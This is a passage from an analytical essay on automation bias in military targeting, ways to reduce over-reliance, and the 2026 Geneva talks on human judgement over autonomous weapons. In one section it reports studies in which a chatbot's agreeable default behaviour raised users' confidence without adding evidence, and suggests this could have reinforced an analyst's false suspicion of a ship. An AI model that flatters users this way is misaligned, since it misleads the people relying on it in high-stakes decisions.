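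The sample is far larger and more varied than Holbrook's, but the researchers could not randomly assign how much people knew about AI, and those who know a lot may differ in other ways, such as education. The study also focused on whether people switched their answers rather than whether they became more accurate, and members of the public are a poor stand-in for trained radar operators.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied a group closer to serving personnel: 62 US military cadets who spent three months on command exercises with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence, check targets and analyse threats. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21. Each cadet then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. They chose once without advice, then again after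 their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians.

Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice after the first advice, and the robot was about as persuasive as the person (49% versus 48%). The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of the 30 changed again. Sixteen of them returned to their original choice.

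The cadets were choosing between values, with no correct answer, so the result doesn't measure accuracy. Every cadet received the two pieces of advice in the same order, and no group chose again without advice, so some of the changes may have come simply from being asked twice. Even so, a recommendation could still sway the cadets after three months of working together. A human adviser changed their choices as often as a machine did, so the result is not evidence that they were especially susceptible to machine advice.

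A chatbot gives its reasons in fluent prose, which may make it more persuasive than a robot that only agrees or disagrees. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports two relevant studies. In January 2026, researchers at Wharton found that users spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper from February found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour affected users as confirming evidence would, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth".

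Neither finding comes from a targeting task, but the Princeton result suggests one way the Chinese ship could have become a target. An analyst who already suspects a ship may ask a leading question, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user will strengthen the suspicion without adding evidence. CNN did not publish the analyst's question, so this is only a possibility.

### Four ways to reduce over-reliance

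In a 2020 experiment on predicting people's incomes, Yunfeng Zhang and two colleagues found that showing the software's confidence scores helped people match their trust to how likely it was to be right. The participants' decisions did not become more accurate, though, partly because they knew little that the software didn't. Confidence scores may also be wrong, as the earlier examples of ship classifiers showed.

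A chatbot may give no confidence score, or one that has little to do with its accuracy. For an intelligence report, showing the evidence is probably more useful. If the report on the Chinese ship had quoted the line of the manifest that supposedly listed nuclear components, a reader could have checked the claim in minutes. In the 1990s, the Navy's TADMUS researchers similarly displayed the evidence for and against each interpretation of a contact.

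People who must commit to a judgement before they see the advice have something to compare it with. Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the advice, and some had to ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the software's recommendation and an explanation. But people liked them less, which is a practical problem because busy staff tend to find ways around procedures they dislike.

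Deciding before seeing the machine's advice is not enough by itself. Everyone in the drone experiment did so, and they still changed most of their answers when the robot's answer was different. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so deciding first may have helped somewhat. It would probably help an intelligence analyst more than a crew with seconds to respond, because the analyst can go back to the documents when the two answers differ.

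Based on the figures from the drone experiment, one person would catch about 34% of a machine's errors, and adding a second reviewer who worked independently would raise the chance of catching a given error to 57%. But it is hard to keep reviewers independent. In 2000, Linda Skitka and three colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to follow a wrong instruction from the automation and to miss a problem it failed to report.

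Even reviewers who never see the machine's answer may repeat its mistakes if they learned the job using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people sorted samples in a simulated medical test with help from software that made one systematic error. When the researchers took the software away, participants kept making the same error and extended it to ambiguous samples. A navy that wanted an independent second opinion would therefore need some reviewers who had trained without its classification software.

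A reviewer ordered to argue against the recommendation might do better than one asked to approve it. The cadets readily changed their minds again after opposite advice, which offers some support for this. But it could also mean that they followed whichever advice came last, in which case the order of speaking would decide the outcome. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing considerations at the same time.

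Skitka's team found that people who were taught about automation bias followed wrong instructions from the automation less often, but were just as likely to miss problems it had failed to report. This is probably because a suspicious operator can check an alarm but has nothing to check when the machine reports nothing. The training would have been relevant to the Patriot crews, whom the Army had taught to trust their computer.

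A short briefing may do little. The robot in the drone experiment warned people that it was fallible and that the decision was theirs. If Horowitz and Kahn's pattern reflects cause and effect, a little knowledge of AI could even replace wariness with misplaced trust. Practice with known errors is more promising. Airport security software sometimes adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage to test the screeners. An intelligence unit could test its analysts the same way with false chatbot conclusions, stopping each one before it left the unit. It would then know what share of errors its analysts catch, a figure missing from everything published about the Chinese ship.

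### Rejecting good advice

Each of these remedies can also make people reject correct advice. The computer on the *Vincennes* correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew believed a shouting colleague instead. In *Algorithm Aversion*, published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and human ones. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform a person. Seeing the human make mistakes did not have the same effect.

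The near-boarding could have that effect on intelligence staff. If an analyst uses AI to write the next report of a nuclear cargo, officers who remember the Chinese ship may dismiss it even if it is true. AI tools may also discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition they need to spot rare exceptions, according to a warning quoted by Defense One (2026). Analysts could then rely too heavily on software that their commanders are too quick to dismiss.

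In a later experiment on this aversion, Dietvorst's team found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts slightly. That option works for an estimate of a ship's arrival time but is less useful for a decision to fire, which can't be changed slightly.

How often a person should overrule a machine depends on which of them is more accurate. If cases are evenly split between threats and civilians, the person is right 72% of the time and the machine 90%, and their errors are independent, then the machine will be right in about 78% of their disagreements. Someone who wanted only to be right as often as possible should then defer to the machine. But mistaking a civilian for a threat does different harm from mistaking a threat for a civilian, and a navy may want a person's doubt to stop an attack even when the machine is probably right. In the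 drone experiment, participants who first took a target for an ally were less likely to change their minds than those who first took it for an enemy.

The figures from that experiment also show the risk of giving a person a veto when attackers are rare. Suppose that 1,000 harmless boats and one attacker approach a ship, and that a machine labels 90% of each correctly. It would wrongly label 100 harmless boats as attackers. A person who saw the labels first would save about 34 of those boats, but would let the attacker through about 9% of the time if the machine had labelled it correctly. A person who judged the same boats without the labels would save 72, but would let the attacker through 28% of the time.

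## The rules meant to keep human judgement over autonomous weapons

A person needs time to check each boat that a machine has labelled, and there may be none when a missile is less than 90 seconds away. Governments have argued for more than ten years about what people must still decide in such cases. Campaigners and the Red Cross want "meaningful human control". The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Diplomats in Geneva debated a draft that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". On most readings, all three standards permit a weapon that fires without a person pressing a button each time.

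### Three standards

No treaty defines meaningful human control. The British organisation Article 36 popularised the phrase in 2013, and supporters of the idea have been working out what it means ever since. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, calls users' functional understanding of a weapon "a key component" of such control. In another comment on the Geneva draft, the coalition added that understanding a weapon's effects depends on the weapon being predictable, reliable and traceable.

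The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the Geneva talks in September 2026 that people must control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. It said the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. The statement is from an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), which is not an official record. The ICRC (2026) also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly.

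The American standard comes from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. Most of its detail concerns designers, who must build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and test them in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from its operator. Commanders and operators must use it with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and their rules of engagement.

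The directive sets no minimum for "appropriate". In a paper for the Geneva talks in 2018, the United States argued that judgement matters more than control, because an operator who approves strikes by reflex controls the weapon but uses hardly any judgement. This is a good reason not to measure human involvement by how often an operator presses a button. But relying on judgement also makes the standard hard to fail, since nobody outside the Pentagon can tell what level of judgement it considers appropriate for a given weapon.

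Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The 2023 text exempts supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at materiel targets. A missile is clearly materiel, but a skiff with four men aboard is hard to describe that way.

The *Rolling text* (2025), drafted in Geneva by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), lists practical measures such as limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. Under the draft, a person must assess the legal obligations, and the system must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. States should also ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself.

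| Standard | Commander | Designer | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meaningful human control | Understand and limit the weapon's effects in this attack | Make its behaviour predictable and traceable | Understand how the weapon works |
| US directive, 2023 text | Use the weapon with care, within the law and the rules of engagement | Test it realistically and make it keep to the intended time and area | Read its status and know how to switch functions on and off |
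| Geneva draft, December 2025 | Assess the law and limit targets, time, area and number of engagements | Prevent unauthorised changes to the mission and allow timely deactivation | Train on what the weapon can and cannot do |

The pilot whose practice Harpoon hit the freighter *Jagvivek* in 1988 arguably met the standard of appropriate judgement, because he chose a proper target on a range he had reason to think was clear. But after launch he could not confine the missile's effects to the target hulk, which is what the ICRC asks for. The Geneva draft's "defined perimeter" would not have protected the freighter either, because by the Navy's account she was inside it.

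### What the experts agreed in September

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The expert group officially adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, but officials had stopped the clock that afternoon and the meeting actually ended early on 5 September.

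In the last week, delegates spent hours on the order of three words. Israel objected that "human judgment and control" could suggest continuous human control of the weapon, and preferred "control and human judgment". Pakistan answered that if "human" describes only the judgement, a reader could conclude that a machine may control itself. The delegates chose Israel's order. Turkey then said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and does not require constant direct control. If other states read it the same way, the phrase adds no new duties for a commander who already obeyed the law.

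According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to the report before it reached consensus. The final version dropped references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These cuts mainly concern the designer's work, and they remove most of what Stop Killer Robots means by understanding a weapon. In a further United Nations transcript, one delegation cautioned that such words have separate technical meanings, and said that a system needs to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement.

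Human Rights Watch also objects that the report now covers only international humanitarian law, the branch that governs conduct in war. The group's chair described the wording as "international law applicable in armed conflict". Norway had argued during the talks that a similar American phrase would still include human rights law where it applies in war, so the report may exclude less law than it appears to.

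The experts agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A warship whose computer can fire on crewed aircraft by itself is therefore probably covered, even if its crew use that function only against missiles.

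EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari, points out that the word "combination" is hard to apply to a network. One ship's radar may find a target, another's computer may validate it and a third may fire, and these roles can change during a battle, so it may be impossible to say in advance which parts make up the weapon. This is a problem for any rule about human judgement, because a commander can hardly predict how a combination will behave if it forms after he has given his orders.

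### What the November conference refused

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. A bloc of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a legally binding protocol, and Jurist reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. Russia held up the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

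Løvold (2026) gives the most detailed account of how the talks ended, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold openly favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday it became a "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed able to explain, and then "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

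At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three neither was in the text. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write it, and only then will governments decide whether it should be binding.

Russia's stated reason was that existing law already covers these weapons. In September, its delegate told a preparatory meeting that Russia saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Outside the formal sessions in November, Russia's head of delegation reportedly also said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

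The United States favoured voluntary norms. In September it had asked for a mandate of several years, with subgroups for legal and technical questions, to work out how existing rules apply. The US and Russian positions had much the same effect on the text, but if Løvold has the order of events right, Russia caused the final move away from "negotiate".

The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The ambassador has a point, since the group's previous task was only to formulate elements of an instrument. But the consensus rule still lets any state stop the new text from becoming binding. Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. South Africa, which also wanted negotiations, had warned in September against leaving the CCW, because it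 includes states with very different military capabilities.

The Pentagon plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together, and wants it to reach initial capability by October 2027, more than a year before the group's mandate runs out (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Judging before the shot

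Singapore told the September meeting that when threats arrive within seconds, a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully while an air-defence system is operating. If so, human judgement has to come at another time. Israel said people can exercise it when they design the system, set its parameters, plan the mission and switch it on. Britain added that article 57 of Additional Protocol I already requires attackers to judge expected effects, which a person can only do before an attack.

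The Aegis combat system, which American cruisers and destroyers carry, has worked this way for decades. Paul Scharre, who visited the Navy's training centre in Virginia, describes it in *Army of None*. Crews write rules called doctrine statements, each of which pairs a description of a contact with a response. In manual mode, people carry out each step. In semi-automatic mode, the system works out how to hit the target and an operator decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the steps, but a person must still fire. In Auto-Special, the computer launches at any contact that fits the statement unless somebody stops it.

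A crew can combine these settings, for example by using Auto-Special for cruise missiles and a more cautious mode for aircraft. A fire inhibit switch blocks every launch until someone turns a key.

The Navy doesn't publish its doctrine statements. A hypothetical one might apply to contacts that fly below 200 feet and faster than 450 knots, come from the east, will pass within two miles of the ship and give no valid IFF reply. The captain could activate it for half an hour while expecting an attack. Used this way, the statement limits the area, duration and type of target, and the mode determines how much the computer may do without human approval.

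On this argument, the captain has decided to attack everything that fits the statement, and the computer carries out his decision. The attack reflects his judgement even though he never saw the target, as long as he could foresee what would fit, the limits hold, and somebody can stop the system in time if circumstances change. He may also judge better beforehand, when he can consult a lawyer and test the statement on recorded tracks without anyone shouting on the voice circuit.

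Iran Air Flight 655 partly supports the argument. It was climbing through 13,500 feet at about 380 knots, so a statement written for low, fast missiles would have ignored it. But if the crew had told Aegis to fire at 20 miles on any unidentified aircraft from Iran that kept approaching and did not answer, the computer would have shot the airliner down sooner, while Captain Rogers was still waiting for better evidence.

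### What a captain can foresee

Commanders make mistakes in situations they did not foresee. People also used their judgement when they set the broad criteria that led a Patriot computer to misclassify a returning Tornado, but they did so in advance, knowing nothing about that night's air traffic.

Even a captain who gets everything right at the start will find his judgement going out of date. Suppose that events which would change his mind, such as a friendly jet returning early, happen at random on average once every T hours. The chance that at least one has happened t hours after he switched the system on is

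$$1 - e^{-t/T}$$

If T is ten hours, the chance is about 5% after half an hour, 33% after four hours and 91% after a day. A statement that matches a captain's judgement at noon can therefore conflict with it by midnight.

Norway raised a legal version of this objection. Article 57 requires attackers to take constant care, so they have to reassess as circumstances change, and a decision made before activation will not always be enough. The treaty's duty is looser at sea, but a captain who learned that a ferry had entered the area could hardly call it reasonable to leave the system running.

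Supporters of judgement in advance can reply that nobody has to foresee every event. Singapore noted that the law requires a judgement of expected effects, not perfect prediction. A captain needs to know which kinds of contact might fit his statement while it is active, which is easier if he chooses a small area and a short time. If he still can't tell, he should leave automatic mode off. This reply succeeds, but it makes the use of automatic mode depend on foresight that captains will sometimes lack and that an enemy will try to deny them.

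### Whether the limits hold

A doctrine statement can refer only to what the ship's sensors measure, such as speed, height and an IFF reply. The sensors cannot measure whether an aircraft is hostile. On the *Gettysburg*, the IFF system was faulty, so an automatic rule that relied on a missing reply would have made the computer fire at the wrong aircraft while staying within its limits.

Software can also change after the captain has approved it. The September talks discussed a provision under which only a person could make or authorise changes to a weapon's mission parameters. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate the law of war, arguing that lawful updates may occur within limits that people have already set. Israel's approach may work for a correction to a radar filter, but if an update changed what counts as a target, the captain would be responsible for a rule he had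 not read.

Some limits are much more reliable because they don't depend on recognising anything, and designers can test them far more thoroughly than a classifier. A timer can switch off automatic mode after 30 minutes, a physical stop can keep a launcher from firing in certain directions, and a counter can stop the weapon after two shots. They restrict how much harm a wrong target selection can do, but they don't make target selection more accurate.

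One important dispute was over whether to limit the number of engagements a weapon could carry out. The December draft listed this number among the things to limit, but the chair's later proposal left it out. Norway, Nigeria, Egypt, Ireland, Portugal and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Norway called it "a very practical way" to keep results in line with what people had intended, because the weapon would need fresh authorisation once it reached the limit.

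The ICRC insisted that measures like these were a minimum, while Canada and Israel treated them as optional, depending on the circumstances. It makes sense to let the size of the area or the number of shots vary, but it is harder to see why a state would need a weapon with no limit on either.

### Whether anyone can stop it

Singapore's example undermines the last premise, because a missile may leave people no time to stop the shot. Automation bias also makes supervisors less likely to try. The argument for judging beforehand seems to depend on people being able to stop the system, but they lose that ability in the cases it was meant for.

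Norway offered the best reply. It took the proposed wording to mean that whenever the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the system. They would not need constant control. That may be impossible for a single interceptor launch, but a crew can still turn off the doctrine statement after one bad launch, or before any launch if they hear that friendly jets are returning early.

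That ability helps only if people use it quickly. On the *Gettysburg*, the order to cease fire took almost five minutes. If a faulty statement produced a launch every ten seconds, someone who took 30 seconds to stop it would be too late for three missiles, and someone who took five minutes would be too late for 30.

A limit of two shots would mean that no more than two could be fired by mistake, however slowly the crew reacted. But it would be disastrous against a salvo of eight missiles. Captains can therefore set a low limit where attackers come one at a time, while in missile defence they have to rely more on a precise description of the target.

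Pakistan saw a further weakness in wording that could let people satisfy the requirement simply by determining, in good faith, that a weapon would comply with the law. Its delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. A conscientious captain who cannot stop his weapon has shown care. Whether he has also exercised control depends on how well the other limits on the weapon work, and a tribunal would be right to ask about them.

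### Missiles in open sea, boats in crowded water

The ICRC wants states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", as opposed to those that become targets through their use, purpose or location. An anti-ship missile is military by nature throughout its flight, and a captain can describe it in advance in terms that a radar can check. He cannot do this for a fishing boat packed with explosives, which is a target only because of its use.

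The amount of harmless traffic matters too. If r harmless contacts an hour enter the area, the statement is active for t hours, and a share m of harmless contacts fit it, the expected number of wrong engagements is

$$E = r\,t\,m$$

The figures below are invented, except that 40 vessels an hour is roughly the traffic in the waters that Singapore's uncrewed boats patrol.

| Doctrine statement | Harmless contacts an hour | Share that fit | Wrong engagements in 30 minutes | In 24 hours |
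| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low, fast missiles in open sea | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Fast boats closing on the ship in a strait | 40 | 1 in 20 | 1 | 48 |

A half-hour limit makes a mistake very unlikely in open sea, but in the strait it still leads to one wrong attack on average. To make the strait as safe, the crew would need a description that fitted only one harmless boat in 20,000, and no combination of speed and course comes close to that.

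Automatic missile defence is harder to justify when friendly aircraft are nearby. A carrier's jets fly low and return from the direction of the enemy, so a target description that suits a lone destroyer could be dangerous in a strike group. A captain who does not know when the jets will come back, as on the *Gettysburg*, cannot foresee which aircraft will match the description. The argument for automatic mode is strongest when a ship is far from airways and friendly aircraft, expects an attack soon, and uses the mode only until the danger has passed.

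With small boats, a captain who thinks carefully beforehand will usually find that he should not approve the statement. If attackers are as rare as in the earlier examples, a boat that fits the description has about a 2% chance of being an attacker, far below the 20% firing threshold. He also has more time to decide than he would with a missile, especially if an uncrewed escort challenges the boat farther out.

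War can change this, because a crew that has watched thirteen gunboats open fire can mark those thirteen on the screen and let the computer decide the order in which to engage them. In September, the experts' chair similarly distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have picked out themselves and a class of targets from which the machine chooses. In crowded water, the crew can reasonably delegate the shooting once people have identified the boats, as long as the computer keeps track of which boats they marked.
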